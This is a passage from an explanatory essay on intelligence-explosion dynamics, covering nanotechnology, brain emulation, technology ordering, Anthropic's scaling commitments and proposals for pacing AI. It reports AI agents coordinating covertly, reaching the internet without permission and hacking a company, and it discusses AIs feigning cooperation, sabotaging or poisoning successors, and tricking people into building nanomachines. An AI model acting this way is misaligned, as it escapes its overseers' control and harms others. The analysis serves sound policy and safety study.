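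Better simulations would reduce the number of experiments, and Drexler argues that machines with programmable positioning would make each experiment faster. However, many of the steps have to be done in order. Researchers need reliable reactions before they can make parts, parts before they can make a machine, and a working machine before they can find out how it wears. If there were 50 such stages between the present experiments and a machine that copies itself, the work would take about four years if AI reduced each stage to a month, and about one year if it reduced each to a week. Running more laboratories in parallel would help within a stage but would not reduce the number of stages.

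Some people have imagined a much faster route. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines Yudkowsky's suggestion that a hostile AI could kill people with tiny machines made of diamond-like material. The computational physicist titotal, who works on simulations at this scale, considers the laboratory work as well as the theory, with help from Moriarty. To build such a machine within days or weeks, an AI would have to get nearly every stage right on the first attempt, using equipment that doesn't exist yet. The CBN results make the chemistry more believable, but not that timetable.

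A more reasonable guess is that nanotechnology would arrive a few years after superhuman AI, though it could take decades if sliding parts or the move from soft to hard materials prove as difficult as Jones expects. A software explosion that lasted months would probably be over before nanotechnology could contribute, but nanotechnology could then greatly increase the computing power available to the resulting AI. Outsiders would probably have some warning. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden leap in dangerous capabilities would be very unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless it came from a secret project.

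## The order in which transformative technologies arrive

An intelligence explosion that began before anyone had working nanotechnology would have to start with ordinary chips, factories and power plants, whereas one that began afterward could start with vastly more hardware. The order affects how abrupt and dangerous an explosion would be, and whether one happens at all.

Software and chip design can each be too weak to sustain acceleration alone but strong enough together, as in the earlier example where *r* was 0.7 for one and 0.6 for the other. With today's factories, better chip designs add computing power slowly, so the software loop would at first run alone and slow down. If factories could copy themselves within days, chips with better designs would reach the AI researchers almost at once, and progress would accelerate even with the same AI software.

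### Nanotechnology before AI

A world with molecular factories but no advanced AI could have a huge hardware overhang, meaning enough computing power already in place to run many AIs, or very strong ones, once the software exists. Nanotechnology might provide 2,000 times as much computing for the same electricity, based on a rough comparison of Drexler's mechanical computers with current chips.

Developers with that much compute could build AI with less insight. With 2,000 times the hardware, they could use algorithms that are 2,000 times less efficient. Closing that efficiency gap would take about four years of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold improvement each year. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post that summarizes part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that abundant hardware also encourages brute-force methods, which probably make AI more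 dangerous. A developer can find a working system by trial and error without learning why it works.

The explosion would also be more abrupt. A company could run 2,000 times as many copies of the first AI researcher as it could on today's hardware. If λ is 0.6 and nothing else holds them up, together they would make progress nearly 100 times as fast. Their algorithms would be further from the limit of efficiency, leaving about 11 more doublings to find. Small groups could afford to take part, and it would be harder to contain an AI by limiting its access to chips.

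An overhang this large requires hardware to improve rapidly while AI software barely improves. If nanotechnology increased computing power gradually, developers would use each increase as it came, and AI might arrive earlier but with a smaller jump in capability.

A different overhang already exists. AI companies have bought enormous numbers of chips to train models and serve customers, and Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers once the models are good enough. If software stalled for five years while the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, that compute would become nearly 400 times larger. An overhang can therefore form without nanotechnology if hardware grows faster than developers learn to use it.

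### Which danger to face first

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks whichever technology comes first. But a superintelligence with good goals could protect them from nanotechnological war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, they must survive the dangers of both. Bostrom concludes that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

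Eliezer Yudkowsky also preferred that AI arrive before nanotechnology in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He thought safe AI would help people considerably in dealing with nanotechnology, but he couldn't see how nanotechnology would make AI safer. Huge nanocomputers would make AI easier to build without making it easier to give the AI good goals, so he counted any increase in computing power as a net negative.

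Yudkowsky also doubted the usual plan for nanotechnology, which was to develop defences before weapons. Attack tends to need less sophisticated technology than defence. Guns came centuries before bullet-proof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

An example with invented figures shows how the argument works. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that ends civilization, and AI has a 20% chance. If people must survive both,

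total risk = 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%.

If AI comes first and a safe AI removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total is only 20%. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions.

| Invented assumptions | Nanotechnology first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technology changes the other's risk | 28% | 28% |
| Safe AI halves the nanotechnology risk | 28% | 24% |
| Safe AI removes the nanotechnology risk | 28% | 20% |
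| Safe AI removes it, and abundant hardware raises the AI risk to 30% | 37% | 20% |
| Safe AI removes it, but the delay lowers the AI risk to 10% | 19% | 20% |

If the total risk is 20% when AI comes first, and nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of its own, then nanotechnology first is the better order only if the extra time cuts the AI risk below about 11%, since 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8. The delay would have to remove almost half of the danger from AI.

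The first row shows that the sizes of the two risks don't by themselves favour either order. The case for developing AI first depends on the assumption that safe AI protects people from nanotechnology while nanotechnology doesn't protect them from AI. The second half is plausible, but the first half requires more than an AI that reliably obeys its owners, because such an AI doesn't remove the risk of war if its owners want to win one. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, and with it weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. Developing AI first would therefore bring the danger from nanotechnology forward, and it would lower the total risk only if whoever controls the AI is able and willing to keep everyone else's nanotechnology peaceful.

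Yudkowsky thought the gap between the two technologies could be as short as a week. In his scenario, an AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the results. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds better machines. AlphaFold now predicts protein shapes well, but no such machine has followed. This suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle, though it doesn't refute him, because designing a working protein machine is much harder than predicting a shape.

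### The price of waiting

The table's last row raises the question of whether delay is worthwhile in itself. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers it by distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition. For example, the longer people live with nuclear weapons and no reliable way to prevent war, the more likely a nuclear war becomes. A step risk comes once, with a transition such as the creation of superintelligence, and making the transition faster doesn't reduce it.

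Delay therefore increases exposure to state risks but gives people more time to prepare for the step. Suppose, again with invented figures, that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. A ten-year delay adds about 1% of risk, so the delay reduces total risk if it cuts an AI risk of 20% to below 19.2%. If other dangers carried a 1% risk each year, the AI risk would have to fall below 11.5%.

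Bostrom considers today's state risks (those that accumulate over time) low enough that delaying superintelligence by a decade would add little risk. This weakens his 2003 paper's case for developing superintelligence "as soon as possible", because superintelligence could arrive later and still precede nanotechnology.

In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei objects that Bostrom may underestimate the other dangers. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilization spreading through space, so at least one step between a lifeless star and such a civilization must be extraordinarily hard. This step, called the Great Filter, could lie in humanity's future. It probably isn't AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers could spread through space just as visibly as they would have. If the filter does lie ahead and isn't AI, something else tends to destroy civilizations,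 perhaps before they build superintelligence, and waiting to build it is more dangerous than it looks.

The hard step could just as well be the origin of life, which weakens this argument. One reader of the post replied that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilization, which makes it more likely that the filter is behind us. An AI could also destroy its makers and then never leave the planet.

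A separate reason for haste is that most people alive now will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. Anyone who cares only about existing people has more reason to gamble on an early superintelligence than someone who gives equal weight to future generations. *Superintelligence 27* itself makes the good counterargument that existing people also have a great deal to lose in a catastrophe once they have a reasonable chance of much longer lives.

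### Whole brain emulation

Machine intelligence could also begin with a copy of a human brain. In *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that researchers could make one by extending existing technologies. The researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan them. Software would then trace every neuron and its connections, and a computer would run the resulting model.

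The roadmap to whole brain emulation assumes that some intermediate level of detail is enough. If neurons and their connections are the right level, for instance, a model that copies them correctly will reproduce memory and thought without copying every molecule. According to a passage quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*, scanning at that level requires only modestly sharper microscopes. Automating the scanning and image processing is harder, and so is inferring a neuron's behavior from its structure.

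Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second with simple model neurons, 10²² with detailed electrical behaviour and 10²⁵ with the chemistry inside cells as well. Nvidia's B200 chip performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so these levels would need very roughly 220 chips, 2.2 million chips and 2.2 billion chips. Processing power is therefore no longer an obstacle if simple model neurons are enough, but it is a very large one if the chemistry matters.

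Progress since 2008 has been faster in mapping brains than in understanding them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covers five animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 302 | Complete wiring map; models reproduce some behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Several whole brains scanned; people still correcting the maps |
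| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete wiring maps; models reproduce some known circuit activity |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Recordings of about a million neurons at once |
| Human | About 86 billion | Greatly simplified simulations approaching the size of a brain |

Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm and roughly $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. That projection is probably optimistic for human brains, because mammals have larger neurons with more complicated shapes, and human proofreaders have to correct the software's mistakes.

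A wiring map is also far from enough to simulate a brain. Researchers have had one for the worm since 1986. In 2011, the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that it was still open in 2025. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next or how chemicals in the brain change its behaviour. No method can yet record every electrical pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so modellers lack the data to fill these gaps.

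The forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the problem into scanning a brain and turning the scan into something that functions. Work on the worm *C. elegans* suggests that the second part is harder, and money for scanning won't solve it. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, found a significant chance of success before 2064 if emulation is feasible at all. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate of a few decades for a human emulation.

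### Why emulations might have come first

Robin Hanson made the best-known case for brain emulations arriving before AI in *The Age of Em* (2016). With a good enough scan, a model of what each type of cell does, and a powerful computer, engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. But building AI seemed to require many separate insights. When Hanson asked AI researchers how far their specialities had come in 20 years, they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human ability.

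Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) predicted that companies would make huge numbers of copies of brain emulations of the most productive people, and that the economy would double about every month. This would be an explosion of labour without any mind cleverer than a human. Nothing since 2016 has refuted Hanson's account of what emulation requires, but he expected AI to progress much more slowly than it has.

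Some people hoped that emulations would be a safer start because they would think in familiar ways, might share human values, and could be easier to keep up with if they were faster than people but no wiser. *Superintelligence 27* gives Bostrom's doubts about each point. Nobody knows how an emulation would behave after engineers began to improve it. Copying someone's values might require a more exact emulation than copying their working skills, and human values don't guarantee good behaviour. The transition might not be slower, either.

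Emulations would not replace AI, so the world would still face a second transition. If emulations carried a 5% risk of their own, they would have to reduce a 20% AI risk to below about 16% to be worth developing first. They might do this by speeding up safety research. Bostrom imagines emulations that run 100,000 times as fast as a human brain and use a six-month lead to work on AI safety, which would give them 50,000 years of thinking time. But that requires hardware that can run them at that speed and a leading group that chooses to use its lead for safety work.

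His greater worry is that researchers attempting emulation might learn enough about the brain to build AI that imitates parts of it, long before they could copy a particular person. Such neuromorphic AI could be powerful without having human motives, and its builders might not understand it, because they would have copied mechanisms they couldn't explain.

Bostrom's worry seems better founded than the opposite hope, which Zanichelli and colleagues report among some people in the field, that AI with a brain-like structure would be easier to align with human values. Present brain models mostly leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that help to control motivation. A half-finished emulation could therefore have what makes people intelligent but lack much of what gives them their motives.

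### Making people more intelligent

Cognitive enhancement through genetic selection, drugs or brain implants would be a slower route to the same kind of feedback loop. More intelligent people could find better ways to increase intelligence, but with genetic methods each round of improvement takes about 25 years. An AI company could complete a hundred three-month rounds in that time. A child born from an embryo selected in 2027 would probably start a research career around 2050.

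Bostrom tentatively thinks that enhancing human intelligence would reduce the danger from AI, even though it would speed up work on AI as well as work on making it safe. AI developers can learn a lot by trial and error, whereas controlling a superintelligence requires people to foresee problems that they may get only one chance to solve. Greater intelligence would help more with foresight than with trial and error. His argument would be weaker if researchers could learn most of what they need about safety by experimenting on less capable AIs.

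Yudkowsky agreed that more intelligent humans would make safe AI easier, but warned that people may not be able to enhance human intelligence first if AI is naturally much easier to develop. Chan and colleagues mention the reverse order as a speculative possibility, in which AI helps develop brain implants that let people think and coordinate much faster.

### Whether anyone can choose the order

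In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, an approach he called differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential technology development* (2022), which recommends prioritizing three kinds of technology. Safety technologies make a particular invention less dangerous, as better containment does for a virus laboratory. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect against harm from another technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

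Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technologies to all knowledge. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* takes up their version, which gives priority to intellectual progress that reduces risk. A better theory of how to control AI would count as such progress even if it produced no new technology.

Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive could change even if all of them will be invented eventually. This is his reply to the common objection that any useful technology will be invented whatever one funder or government does. A vaccine that arrives a year before an outbreak is far more useful than one that arrives a year after it. He also observes that scientists who call cuts to their funding futile rarely call increases futile.

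The objection that people can change the order only a little is harder to answer. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Yudkowsky points out that a small group with enough money and talent can speed up a technology, but slowing one down takes the cooperation of a majority, and stopping one may take everybody's. He therefore advises people to ask how much they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology.

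Emulation shows the limits of speeding up a technology with more funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it, so extra money could make a large difference to the field. But suppose emulation is 30 years away and has to arrive in three. If λ were 0.6, as in the earlier examples for AI, making progress ten times as fast would take about 46 times as many people, or about 23,000. Zanichelli and colleagues count no more than about 5,000, even when they include everyone in overlapping fields. Much of the work also has to happen in sequence.

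Technologies can also be too closely connected to develop one without advancing the other. Funding brain emulation might produce neuromorphic AI, and AI already does most of the tracing that makes brain maps affordable. The principle is more useful where the gap is short and the protective technology doesn't advance the dangerous one, as with vaccines and with tests for AI misuse.

### The order of abilities within AI

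Different AI capabilities may also arrive at different times. Chan and colleagues expect that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because they have the data, can check many results on a computer, and would gain a large advantage over competitors if they succeeded.

Capable robots are likely to arrive after AI that can do research, because robots have to deal with the physical world. This order favours a software explosion, which could begin while AI still depends on people to build its chips and power stations. If capable robots came first instead, they could expand industry for years before AI could do research. AI research would then start with a much larger stock of chips, and the explosion could be more abrupt.

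The order also affects how much warning society gets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argues that AI could overwhelm institutions before it becomes superhuman, because AI that only matches human experts could supply billions of artificial workers. The upheaval could destroy the institutions needed to handle later risks. That is plausible if companies sell such AI widely as soon as they have it. If they use it mainly for their own research, superintelligence could come before most of the upheaval, while institutions are intact but unprepared.

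Biology is the clearest example of how an unlucky order could do harm. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, transport and inject every dose of a vaccine. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December, so instant design would have saved about two days out of eleven months. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that AI that can help make biological weapons could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. They are less worried about the order in computer security, where AI can speed up defence as well as attack, although organizations may still be slow to install fixes.

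By December 2026, several of the older scenarios were no longer possible. AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level human supervision by August, while nanotechnologists were still placing a few atoms at a time and no one had convincingly emulated even a worm's brain. So AI became able to do substantial research without nanocomputers, emulations or a generation of genetically enhanced scientists. The scenario in which robots transform industry before AI transforms research was also ruled out. Nanotechnology or emulation could still come before superintelligence, but probably only if AI progress stalled for many years.

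This is roughly the order that Bostrom and Yudkowsky preferred, but the benefit they expected depends on the AI being safe. It is also uncertain whether dangerous abilities or the safeguards against them will come first, and the gaps between them are short. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and modify, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a company's safeguards prevent its newest model from helping to make a virus, the world may have only about four months before an open model has the same ability without reliable safeguards.

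## Whether people, governments or AI systems would hold the process back

The obstacles examined so far could slow an intelligence explosion even if everyone wanted one. But people might choose to prevent one, and so might the AI systems themselves. Chalmers allowed for this in his premises, each of which holds only in the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. His examples were disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

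A disaster would probably only delay the process unless it wiped out humanity. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would cut off most of the supply of new AI chips, but the software loop could continue on existing ones. After a worse disaster, survivors could start again from published research, though it might take them generations.

A much smaller disaster might have more effect if AI caused it, because it could persuade people to act. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the incident as one of two reasons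 for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

A lack of interest stops the process only if nobody who could continue it wants to. If the leading company loses interest and a competitor is six months behind, the delay is about six months. Chalmers saw the same problem with AI systems, since a single one that strongly wanted a more intelligent successor might be enough to continue the process, unless other AIs kept it under control. Only active prevention could hold everyone back, and it would have to keep working.

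### What Anthropic has committed to

Companies will see the evidence of an explosion first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for automated AI research, which the company reaches if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects "dramatic acceleration" in AI capabilities. For the second, the rate of improvement must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

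Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant because other factors slow it. A strong feedback loop could therefore go unflagged as long as something else offset it.

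Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research and to log all critical AI development work, with AI searching the logs for threats from staff or from AI systems. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and to publish its findings, subject to outside review. None of these measures would stop AI development, which Anthropic has committed to delaying only under certain conditions.

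| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good |
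| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes a likely situation in a close race, and probably the most dangerous one. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

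### What it told investors and what it has done since

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Yang (2026) reports on the Chinese news site DoNews that Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

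On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Four days earlier, Cotra had argued from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

Relying on expectations can give earlier warning than benchmark trends, which show an acceleration only after the research that caused it. But Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast. The company didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It is therefore unclear whether the commitments in the table apply yet.

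Delaying only a model's release would make misuse by the public less likely, but it wouldn't slow the feedback loop, which runs on internal use. It could even speed the loop up, because chips that would have served customers could be used for research instead.

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

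Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would total only 12 weeks. If each round of the loop takes three months, a 14-day wait lengthens the round by at most 15%, and by less if older models keep working on research during the wait, while a 90-day wait could double the round's length.

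A fixed wait has more effect as the loop gets faster. If rounds shrank to a week, a 14-day wait could triple their length. A wait also sets a minimum generation time, which rules out a singularity according to Ord's proof. But 26 rounds a year could still bring many years' worth of progress.

### What governments could do

Chan and colleagues make three proposals. The first is for governments to monitor automated research, because companies use their best AI internally before anyone else sees it. Companies would report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, what share of research contributions comes from AI, how staff oversee the AI and what goes wrong. Governments could also place auditors inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.

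Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. A government could allow further development only if safety measures are adequate, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It could require companies to test some systems on isolated networks, and work with data centres on ways to pause particular research workloads. They warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

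They also propose preparing for an explosion that goes ahead anyway, with emergency plans, better defences against biological attacks and safeguards on governments' use of AI. These must be ready in advance because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

Existing laws give governments some information about AI used inside a company but little power to stop it. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. The state can seek fines but can't halt research. As enacted, the law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer. New York has a similar law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes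 going further, with regular reports on each developer's overall risk and reviews by independent evaluators.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, order companies to withdraw them from the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company that used its best model only for research could argue that the Act doesn't apply, and a withdrawal order would have no effect on a model that wasn't on the market. Regulators could reply that the Act's introductory text excludes internal use only when that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others, and that this research produces the company's next product.

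Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. Competition law may even hinder a slowdown. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, yet all of them may be worse off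 than if they had all slowed down.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement. He concluded that the company would not slow down alone. The 14-day wait and the six-week delay are small exceptions.

An agreement could hold if it included everyone close to the frontier and if they stood to lose more than they gained by cheating. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, Anthropic's conditions for a pause are that developers and governments, particularly in the United States and China, stop at the same time and that an independent party can verify it. Amodei thinks a speed limit would be easier to accept than a halt because each country would give up little strategic advantage. In ABC News'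 *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. He still considers a speed limit harder to agree on than shared testing before release or a ban on AI-designed biological weapons.

Whether an agreement to limit AI research would hold depends largely on how quickly inspectors would notice a violation. If they took three months, a cheater would gain three months of progress at today's pace, but 30 months' worth if AI had made progress ten times as fast. An agreement that would hold now might therefore fail during an intelligence explosion. Inspectors can easily find a large data centre, but they would have more trouble telling whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to do research. Evaluators inside a company could check, but China and the United States may not admit each other's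 evaluators.

### Whether an AI would refuse

I. J. Good worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib developed this worry into a fuller argument. People fear superhuman AI because they don't know how to give it goals compatible with their own, and it might be powerful enough to override them. Salib argues that an AI able to build a stronger successor would face the same danger. If it couldn't ensure that the successor shared its goals, building one might be the surest way to defeat those goals. Good proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because retraining a system can change its goals.

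Salib's argument requires an AI that has lasting goals, understands the threat to them and is able to refuse. One reply is that an AI may want only to finish its current task, and so not care what a later model does. Amodei writes that in the Hugging Face incident, agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. This suggests that AI agents don't always put their own survival first, but it doesn't refute the argument, since an agent can give up its existence and still care whether its goals succeed.

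An AI might also work out how to build successors that share its goals, since it could run experiments on copies of itself and might become better at alignment research than people are. It would then have no reason to hold back, but people wouldn't necessarily benefit, because the goals it passed on would be its own. Many improvements, such as code that runs the same model more cheaply, don't affect the AI's goals at all, so what Ord calls a labour explosion could continue even if the AI refused to build anything more intelligent.

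Finally, companies may train AI systems to go ahead with the research. They reward models for completing research tasks, so they would see a model that declined as faulty and retrain or replace it. An AI that expected this might pretend to cooperate. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, for example by shaping the successors' goals. Salib's argument therefore gives some reason to expect AI systems to resist, but they might do so through secret sabotage, and a single willing model could be enough for the process to continue.

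### The case that slowing down is feasible

Only a few companies can build frontier AI, and most of their chips come from one manufacturer, which relies on one supplier for its most advanced chipmaking machines. Few technologies have been so easy to restrict by controlling supply. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September 2026. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has said it will do the same.

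Even a temporary slowdown can be useful. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough to reveal what goes wrong. Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposed cap on research compute would provide one extra year while companies continued to serve customers.

The United States could also start slowing AI development without China. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic regulation would slow China as well, partly because American companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to draw on. Investors may accept some delay too. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day waiting period, though a wait that short costs little.

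### The case that it is not

Executives have endorsed slowing down together, but this requires nothing of them until an agreement exists. ABC News lists global competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause before it ever had to act on it. Companies distrust one another's motives, and outsiders distrust them too. Analysts at Fudan University note that some observers linked Anthropic's call for a pause to its share offering, because it had reportedly filed the first papers only days earlier.

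Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks its benefits are too great to give up.

Restrictions on chips also become less effective over time. Epoch AI estimates that training becomes six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. Regulators would then have to watch far more companies or restrict the publication of algorithms as well. If chip production continued during a pause, the unused computing power would also make the eventual explosion more abrupt. A lasting pause would therefore have to limit hardware too, and governments would have to maintain those limits for decades while the reward for breaking them grew.

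These difficulties are much more serious for a permanent ban than for a delay of a year or two. A delay requires cooperation mainly from the few companies near the frontier, and only until others can catch up. A delay is therefore more realistic, but it would have to begin before AI research accelerates so much that a few months of undetected cheating would give the cheater a decisive lead.
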